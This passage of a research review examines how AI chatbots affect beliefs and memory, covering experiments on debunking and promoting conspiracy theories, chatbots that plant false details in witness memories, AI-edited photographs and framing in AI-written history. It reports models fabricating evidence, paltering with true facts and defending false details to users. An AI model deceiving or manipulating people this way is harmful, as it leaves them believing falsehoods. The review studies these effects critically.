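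The study can't establish that this is a sign of dependence on the AI, as Rani and colleagues believe, because it had no group that judged the same items for a month without a chatbot. People may have become bored or tired, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting harm, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on these judgements was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The clearest conclusion is that people did not improve, even though some said that the chatbot had taught them to recognise false news. Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical of the chatbot at first but came to trust it over the month.

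People who had more conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions judged fake headlines somewhat more accurately afterwards. But the researchers looked at 21 features of the conversations, and this link was only just significant, so it could easily be chance.

### Headlines and well-established facts

None of these experiments shows people losing a belief they had held firmly. In the 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, people initially rated true headlines at about 3.3 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so they barely believed them. One true headline was about rats besieging a Chipotle restaurant in New York and eating its avocados. Doubting a story like that is quite different from doubting a fact people know well, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean.

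Researchers sometimes deliberately choose unfamiliar headlines. *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, a study of adolescents, used true stories that were at least a year old and had little to do with major world events, so that participants would probably not know them. This is a sensible way to study how people judge new information, but it leaves out what they already know.

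When belief is this weak, a large change can be reasonable. If we treat the 1-to-5 scale as a probability from 0 to 100%, a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines from about 57% to 34%. Under the earlier formula for deferring to an adviser, that drop is right for someone who thinks the AI is correct 72% of the time. This AI was correct less often than that, but people had no way of knowing. Someone who trusted the AI equally but was 97.5% sure of a fact should drop only to about 94% when the AI disputes it.

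However, people do not always follow the formula. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students felt about that sure of their answers, and 17% still gave them up after only a hint. Firm beliefs should be harder to change than beliefs about headlines, but we can't use the formula to predict how much harder.

The preprint also tested trivia, which does not depend on recent news, such as the true statement that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. True trivia averaged 3.81 after an honest verdict and 2.43 after a deceptive one, a bigger gap than for true headlines. Explanations made no clear difference. So a fact does not have to be recent for people to doubt it. But people rated their knowledge of true trivia at 2.28 out of 5, the same as for true headlines, and most of these facts were probably new to them.

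A few of the trivia statements were common knowledge, such as the fact that the rings on the Olympic flag interlock. Ratings of those statements would be better evidence of how people judge established facts, but Danry and colleagues report only averages over all the statements.

Tests that use news headlines may also overstate how often an AI misleads people about established facts. A model without web search has no information about events after its training, but its training data usually covers well-known facts many times over, so it should misjudge those facts less often than recent news.

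## Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories, which attribute major events to secret plots by powerful people, are a better test of whether an AI can change what people already believe. Many people already have an opinion about whether astronauts landed on the moon, while few had one about rats in a Chipotle restaurant before they read the headline. Researchers have had AI systems argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

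### Talking believers out of a theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated theirs at least 50. The AI then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, and addressed the person's own reasons. A control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

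Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly a fifth in each. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but 27% of the first study's debunking group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. Belief had not risen again when the researchers contacted the first study's participants after ten days and after two months.

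A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims the AI made in a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The AI did not clearly lower belief in these theories, but with so few people the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

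The exact figures may change slightly. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrections reduced the total sample from 2,190 to 2,094, but the data still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

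Other experiments support the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, and belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among controls.

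Strongly held beliefs changed too. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those who believed the claims most strongly changed their minds the most. In the 2024 experiments, however, the effect was only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

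### Arguing for the theory

The 2024 paper left open whether an AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as it debunked them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. They allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

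The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the standard version had instructions to use only true statements. The fourth compared four of the most advanced models available at the time. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI argued for.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
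|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true statements | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. Standard GPT-4o argued for the theories as readily as the version without safeguards. One person was 49% sure that the government uses "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

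GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people the model was supposed to convince.

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for the theory moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the average starting rating was 55, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference.

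In the first experiment, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as slightly stronger than the debunking AI's, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and said it had told them more that was new. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. This difference was small, and in the second experiment it was not quite statistically significant. Still, misleading people did not lower their trust in AI, at least until they found out.

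### Correcting the false claims

Everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a theory then learned that it might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The person who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

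Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the harm, and people did end up believing their theory less than they had at the start. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 to 13 points below their starting belief, and about 6 to 10 points below people who were misled and then corrected. Some of this gap may exist because the correction rebutted the first AI's claims, not the theory as a whole.

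The conditions for the correction were also close to ideal. It came within minutes, and the second AI had a full transcript of the first conversation. The researchers measured belief only during that session, so the experiment can't show whether the correction lasted.

### An AI that may only use true statements

The instruction to use only true statements cut the rise in belief by more than half and hardly affected debunking. An automated fact-check rated 6% of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories as false, down from 23% without the instruction.

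The AI failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the others, the AI still raised belief by nearly two-thirds as much as it had without the instruction. By a rough calculation, this smaller increase explains about three-fifths of the improvement and the failures explain the rest.

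Accurate statements can still mislead when someone selects them to suggest a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in the second experiment, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore not be enough to protect people. A propagandist who controls the model's instructions can also leave out any that require accuracy, so a safeguard against deliberate misuse would have to be part of the model itself, as it seems to have been in GPT-5.2.

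### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI debunked the theory, the proportion of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22 points. When the AI promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically reliable.

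People may worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. If so, a misleading AI could change private beliefs more than it changes public discussion. But nobody actually posted anything, and people often talk about conspiracy theories in private.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

If people believe a chatbot because they think machines are neutral, the same arguments should persuade them less when they think a person is making them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Everyone was actually talking to GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

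The label made no detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. When people in the "expert" group later described the conversation, 45% clearly thought they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the "expert" group, but the result was the same when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

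In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. People saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when the subject is their health, or that attitudes to chatbots have worsened.

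However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, apparently about a third of the group that was told so. They made no such exclusion in the AI group. People who doubt what researchers tell them may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them from only one group could have made the human label look more effective than it was.

Neither study suggests that the AI label makes arguments more persuasive. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less persuasive when they think it is politically biased. When Costello and colleagues combined three debunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

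### Evidence and what looks like evidence

One view of these experiments is that evidence persuades people. This would favour the truth in the long run, because true claims usually have more and better evidence. The other view is that a model can produce plausible evidence for either side, and people cannot check it during a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have contributed to the main research behind both views.

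*Just the Facts* provides the best support for the first view. In it, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the usual version. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them, presenting the conversation as a debate, or halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference, though the experiment could have detected only a large one. In a second experiment, a single message written for the person was about 79% as effective as a full conversation.

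The effect weakened greatly only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. The AI then told more stories and used more metaphors, and belief fell by just 3.8 points. Those replies were presumably as fluent as the others, so fluency alone seems to have done little to change these beliefs.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, while a list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point. The facts may work better when the AI connects them to a person's own reasons for believing the theory.

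Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution. This made people doubt the conspiracy theories, but it did not clearly increase their trust in the official explanation.

The experiments in which the AI promoted theories support the second view and are compatible with *Just the Facts*. If people respond to what looks like evidence, removing it should make an AI less persuasive, whether or not the evidence is true. More than 80% of the claims that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made for the theories were false, yet both models were very persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most with a lower share of false claims (41%), so making more false claims does not seem to make a model more convincing.

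The truth may still have some advantage, but that advantage seems to depend more on the model and its instructions than on people's ability to spot falsehoods. In the last quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues, true answers had a statistically reliable advantage only when human advisers defended them.

### People who accept the settled account

Nobody in the experiments by Costello and colleagues began by firmly rejecting the theory. Someone who rates a moon-landing hoax at 55 out of 100, for example, already doubts that the landings happened. The experiments therefore show that an AI can deepen existing doubts, but they don't show whether it can create doubts in someone who is sure of the accepted account.

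We can only estimate how much someone confident that a theory is false would change their mind. In the first experiment, average belief rose from about 55% to 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the same arguments had the same effect on the odds for someone who gave the theory a 3% chance, their belief would rise to about 5%.

This may be too low. The debunking experiments started with people who were about 80% sure of a theory on average, and belief fell even among the most certain. If an AI can shift confident believers in a false theory by 10 points or more, it might also shift people who are confident that the theory is false. But people who accept the settled account may know good evidence for it, which would make them harder to mislead.

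## False memories after talking to a chatbot

The experiments described so far asked people what they believed or knew. Others have tested people's memory of something they saw or read a few minutes earlier, after an AI had introduced false details. Many of these build on the work of Elizabeth Loftus, an American psychologist who has spent about fifty years studying how easily memories change. She also co-authored three of the main AI experiments.

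### The misinformation effect

In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The answers depended on whether the question used the verb "smashed", "hit" or "contacted". In a 1978 experiment by Loftus and two colleagues, people saw slides of an accident, and some then answered a question that mentioned the wrong traffic sign. When these people later had to pick the sign they had seen, they chose the wrong one more often than the others did.

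Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. The false information may permanently overwrite the original memory. The original may instead survive but become harder to reach because the newer memory blocks it. Or both memories may be available, with the false one coming to mind more easily because it is more active. Memory also may not change at all, and people may report the wrong sign because they think the researchers expect it or know better than they do. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that lead participants to answer this way.

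Gaps in memory can also produce a misinformation effect without anyone losing a memory. Suppose 40 out of 100 people remember the sign they saw, and the other 60 have no idea what it was. If they choose between two signs, half of the 60 guess correctly, so 70 people are right. If all 100 have first read the false claim that it was the other sign, the 60 choose that one, and only 40 people are right. Accuracy is 30 percentage points lower, even though the 40 people who remembered the sign still remember it.

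*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), a replication co-authored by Loftus, tested several of these explanations. In the first of three online experiments, people watched a car accident created in the video game Grand Theft Auto. In a second session, they read statements supposedly from other witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. People who read about the wrong sign chose the correct one less often than the control group did.

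In the second experiment, people bet points on their answers according to how confident they were, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered. They also chose between four signs instead of two. The effect was smaller but did not disappear, so compliance seems to explain only part of it. The extra options may also have helped shrink it. In the example above, only 15 of the 60 people with no memory would guess correctly among four signs, so misleading them would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

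In the third experiment, people read the false information before they saw the accident, and it did not mislead them. If people report a false sign because it is more active in memory, reading about it first should still have misled some of them. The result therefore suggests that false information normally overwrites or blocks the earlier memory. Wiechert and colleagues warn that the reversed order may itself explain the result, for example because people had seen the real sign more recently.

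### A robbery and a police chatbot

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) adapted Loftus's method to chatbots. They showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent security recording of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery. The other 50 were the control group.

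Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned a robber with a tattoo, although none of them had one. Answering yes or no to such a question leaves the false detail unchallenged.

A third of these people answered the questions on an online form. Another third answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that did not react to their answers. The rest talked to a generative chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, that commented on their answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

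After another break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Chan and colleagues counted a rating above 4 on any of the five false details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the questions again.

| | False memories out of five, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 |
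| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the same day, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who had filled in the form. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could easily be due to chance, so the chat format alone seems to have mattered little, and the generative chatbot's comments made the larger difference.

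Chan and colleagues also express the 1.82 as 36.4%, the average share of the five details that people in that group wrongly remembered. This is easy to mistake for the share of people who were wrong. In *AI Doesn't Just Lie, It Can Make You Believe It*, a 2025 newspaper column, Flam wrote that about a third of the people who got misleading questions later remembered the robbers arriving by car. But the 36.4% covers all five details, including that a robber wore a brown hoodie, and getting the colour of a hoodie wrong is a much smaller mistake than remembering a car that was never there.

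### What the chatbot said about people's answers

The generative chatbot's mistakes were part of the study's design. When one person answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct and repeated the false detail that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and it praised the person's attention to detail. The person therefore encountered the false detail several times in about a minute, along with new things to imagine.

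Another person said they weren't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. The person later reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues connect their results to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy fits the first conversation but not the second, since a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there was no tattoo. The chatbot had instructions to support the false detail whether or not the person accepted it. The experiment shows what can happen when an interviewer suggests an error and then defends it. It provides much less evidence about a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake and has no police records to cite.

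A human interviewer could have made the same comments. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus says, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." In earlier experiments with human interviewers, confirming people's mistakes created more false memories.

The MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers work, describes AI systems as having "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The robbery experiment can't support this, because nobody in it talked to a human interviewer. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test and misled them about as much as a human did. People have also produced much larger distortions without AI. In Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" study, researchers persuaded a quarter of the participants that they remembered getting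 lost in a shopping centre as children. In a larger replication, the figure was 35%.

Some of the 1.82 false memories may have been inferences rather than memories. If the police say their records show a tattoo, someone who doesn't remember one can reasonably think there probably was one. The final questions asked what people had seen, but the experiment had nothing like the bets that Wiechert and colleagues used to discourage people from reporting what they had only been told.

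The study also did not test people's memories before the interview. Participants had watched a silent recording once, and many had probably not noticed whether the robbers wore a backpack or had tattoos. As with the traffic signs, false details may have filled gaps in their memory more often than they replaced something people knew.

### How sure people were

Chan and colleagues report that all three kinds of misleading interview made people more confident in their false memories, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They subtracted 4 from the rating of each false memory, so a 5, 6 or 7 became a confidence score of 1, 2 or 3. The average should therefore be at least 1, but it was 0.48 in the control group, 0.84 with the form and 0.81 with the scripted chatbot. It was 1.02 with the generative chatbot.

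Chan and colleagues found that confidence in false memories averaged 0.48 in the control group and 1.02 in the generative chatbot group. Because the scores ran from 1 to 3, an average below 1 means that zeros must have been included, presumably for people who had no false memories. A group's average would then rise when more of its members had a false memory, even if none of them felt any surer. For example, the same averages would result if 40% of the control group and 85% of the chatbot group had at least one false memory, and the average confidence of these people was 1.2 in both groups.

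Confidence in true memories hardly differed, averaging 2.26 after the generative chatbot and 2.28 in the control group. Chan and colleagues suggest that the false details affected only the parts of the memory they concerned, so being misled about a tattoo, for example, did not make people doubt everything else they had seen.

The researchers also tested whether any of 17 characteristics made people more vulnerable to false memories. People who had used chatbots less had more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general, which is hard to explain. With that many characteristics, one or two links could have appeared by chance. Trust in the AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking had no detectable effect, although both predicted how people responded when Shaw and Nave's assistant gave wrong answers.

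### One week later

The generative chatbot group had almost exactly as many false memories after a week as on the first day. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots create unusually stable false memories. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled, so the generative group went from 3.4 times as many as the control group to 1.8 times as many. The difference between the groups shrank by more than a third, from 1.28 details to 0.82.

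Ordinary forgetting probably explains some of the control group's rise. The first test may also have contributed, because its questions exposed even the control group to some suggestion. Everyone had to answer whether they saw the robbers arrive by car and whether one had a tattoo, and those details may have seemed familiar a week later.

After a week, the generative chatbot group still had reliably more false memories than the control group, but not reliably more than the people who used the form or the scripted chatbot. The evidence that a generative chatbot causes more lasting false memories than a misleading form is therefore weak, although with just under 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

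### Facts from an article people had just read

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closer to the everyday situation of reading about a subject and then discussing it with an AI. They gave 180 people one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and divided them into five groups of 36. Two groups read a summary of the article by OpenAI's GPT-4o, two discussed the article with it, and a control group did nothing further. Half of the summaries and half of the conversations were honest, and the rest mixed false points with the facts.

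People then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and five were false. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence in each answer.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group, according to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post about the experiment. A ratio like this can make an effect sound larger than it is. In the robbery experiment, a ratio of 3.4 came from an increase of about one and a quarter details out of five.

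The misleading summary had a weaker effect. People who read it had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Conversation may be more persuasive than a summary, as it was in the experiments on quiz answers. A conversation also takes longer and can return to the same false point several times, so the format may not be the only reason for its stronger effect.

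Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups were. This is the most direct evidence from the memory experiments that an AI can make people less sure of something they had learned correctly.

However, the misleading chatbot may not have lowered anyone's confidence. An honest summary or conversation repeats the article's facts, which should make people surer of them. The misleading conversation spent some of that time on things the article did not contain. A comparison with the control group, which saw the facts only once, would show whether people lost confidence or only missed the benefit of a second review. Some loss of confidence would also have been reasonable, as it is when a good adviser disagrees with someone's quiz answer.

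The finding that people had fewer correct memories may partly repeat the finding that they had more false ones. Someone who says that a false point was in the article is scored as having one more false memory and one fewer correct memory, because the correct answer was "no". Flam reports that people kept less of the real information after both misleading summaries and misleading chats, but in Hedrih's account the difference for summaries was again too small to rule out chance.

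In one example from the blog post, the chatbot introduced a false point while discussing the shoplifting article. It mentioned rumours that government grants for shop security were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the person thought about the balance between security and privacy. Like the question about the robbers' car, this puts the false claim in the background and draws attention to something else.

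A person could remember that message perfectly and still fail the test if they forgot that the rumour came from the chatbot, not the article. Psychologists call this a source monitoring error, and people make similar errors with false facts they pick up from stories and films. This kind of error may be less serious than a changed belief, since someone can think the article mentioned a rumour without believing it. But it could also make the rumour more believable if they trust the article more than the chatbot.

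### Edited photographs

An AI can alter memories without any conversation or explanation. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs for about five seconds each. The photographs included a wedding, news events and a portrait of an astronaut. After playing Pac-Man, people saw the set again in one of four versions, then answered a question about each original photograph.

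The researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the photographs. They changed a woman's expression, removed signs of melting ice and added a military vehicle, among other things. Two of the groups saw five-second videos made by another AI tool from the original or edited photographs. The table covers the 12 photographs that had an edited version.

| Second viewing | False memories out of 12 | Correct memories out of 12 | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
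|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. They also had about a third fewer correct memories. The groups did not differ on the 12 photographs that were never edited, so the result was not due to one group having worse memory overall.

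The comparison exaggerates the harm somewhat. The control group saw the originals twice, so it had twice as long to learn them. A group that saw them only once would probably have made more mistakes, narrowing the gap. People had also seen two versions of the same picture within a few minutes, so some may have remembered the added vehicle correctly but forgotten which version it was in.

The confidence figures may have the same problem as those in the robbery experiment, which is that people without any false memories were counted as zero. That could explain why ratings were nearly twice as spread out in the control group as in the group that saw edited photographs. If one in ten people in the control group had no false memories, the average for the rest would be about 5.0, the same as for edited photographs. Confidence in correct memories did not reliably differ between the groups.

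Everyone saw a label saying that the second set of pictures was AI-enhanced, and the introduction had described that set as filtered versions of the first. Participants still formed false memories. But the label did not say what had changed, and because no group saw the edited pictures without it, the experiment can't show whether the label reduced false memories.

### Writing a witness statement with GPT

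The misleading chatbots in these experiments were following instructions. A witness might also ask an ordinary chatbot to help write down what they saw. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tell Me What I Missed*. Their 28 participants watched a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery and, fifteen minutes later, wrote a statement with the help of GPT-4.

Thirteen people used standard GPT-4. For the other 15, the researchers instructed it to follow official guidance for interviewing witnesses, so it asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading ones, such as whether the vehicle was red. Chan and colleagues' chatbot had asked leading questions instead of open ones.

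An hour after finishing their statements, people took a 50-question memory test. Both groups got about 24 right, so the better questions did not improve memory for facts. People who had used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly, but this was one of several comparisons and only just statistically significant.

The groups may also have differed in how well people judged their own memories. Among people who used the guided version, those who felt they understood the event more clearly also tended to score higher on the memory test. The researchers found no such link among people who used the ordinary version, but those who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to think GPT's output was accurate. If that pattern is real, it is worrying, because a witness's confidence would reflect their opinion of the chatbot more than the quality of their memory. The groups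 had only 13 and 15 people, so both patterns could be due to chance.

Everyone in the study used GPT, so the study can't show whether writing with a chatbot changes memory. One participant recalled someone kicking away the intruder's gun, although Zhou and colleagues say no weapon is clearly visible in the video. The participant may have misremembered, guessed or made a reasonable inference from what people in the video did. Without a statement written before the conversation, we can't tell whether the chatbot influenced the participant's account.

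### Remembering whose idea it was

People can also forget that something came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas, each a few words long, half of them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They then wrote a sentence about every idea, using the chatbot for half of the sentences.

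About a week later, people saw their sentences mixed with 20 that were not theirs. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and rated how sure they were from 0 to 100.

| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 85 |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80 |
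| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |
| AI | Person | 38% | 80 |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they later claimed it as their own 62% of the time. They were less accurate than random guessing, yet about as confident as in the other cases where they had used AI. Among these answers, the more confident ones were slightly less likely to be right.

The test explains some of this. It showed people the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of them said they used clues such as tone, grammar and length to work out what the AI had done. Such clues are useful when the idea and the sentence came from the same author. When a person has rewritten the AI's idea, the sentence sounds like them, so the clues lead them to the wrong answer. People were much better at remembering who wrote the sentence, answering correctly between 79% and 92% of the time.

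Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a sentence remembered where its idea came from only 39% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, slightly more often that the idea was their own. They remembered who had written the sentence an estimated 62% of the time, and otherwise guessed more often that it was the AI.

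Nobody in the study worked with a human partner, so the problem may not be specific to AI. Earlier research found that people who brainstorm together sometimes claim one another's ideas without realising it. Participants also had to copy the chatbot's ideas from the chat without adding anything, which kept those ideas more separate from their own than usual. In ordinary use, people often edit suggestions as they use them, which could make the source even harder to remember.

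The study also did not include factual claims. If people forget the source of facts in the same way, rewriting an AI's answer could make its mistakes harder to catch, because people have little reason to check something they think they already knew.

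## Questions about history and about what might have been

People learn history from teachers, relatives, books and films, and often forget which of these a particular fact came from. They also have few ways to check the fact. Someone who asks why a strike failed in 1919 can't test the answer against experience and can only compare it with other accounts, which takes more effort than most people put into a casual question.

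Historical facts also tend to come as part of a story. An account of a strike covers who did what, in what order and why, so readers may judge whether the whole story makes sense instead of whether each part is true. An invented meeting can fit the story as well as a real one. Even an accurate story can influence people, because its author chose which facts to include and how to describe them.

### Four versions of two protests

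Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this last kind of influence in a preregistered experiment with 1,912 Americans. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. They also read about a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

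The researchers randomly assigned people to read slightly shortened Wikipedia accounts or one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. After each text, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

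| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small. If we picked one reader of the default version and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would have the more liberal opinion only about 54% of the time. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. On their scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal, and the two averages fall on either side of the halfway point, 3.5.

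Every version was factually accurate, so the experiment shows the effect of framing and provides no evidence of false beliefs. A test of factual knowledge would not have detected this effect. The experiments on conspiracy theories had already shown that an AI can mislead people with accurate statements when someone instructs it to. Here, the default version seems to have influenced people even though nobody had asked the model to persuade them.

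However, the experiment had no group that read nothing, and the researchers did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, so the default version may have made people more liberal, or Wikipedia may have made them more conservative. GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events also tended to have a liberal framing, even when the researchers did not tell it to act as a historian, which is some evidence that the model has a slant of its own.

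The result for the default version is also the least certain of the three. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, about 0.2 points each, and the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default version had no statistically reliable effect on any of the three groups analysed separately. Dividing the sample makes small effects harder to detect, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect in any group, which is hard to reconcile with an overall effect.

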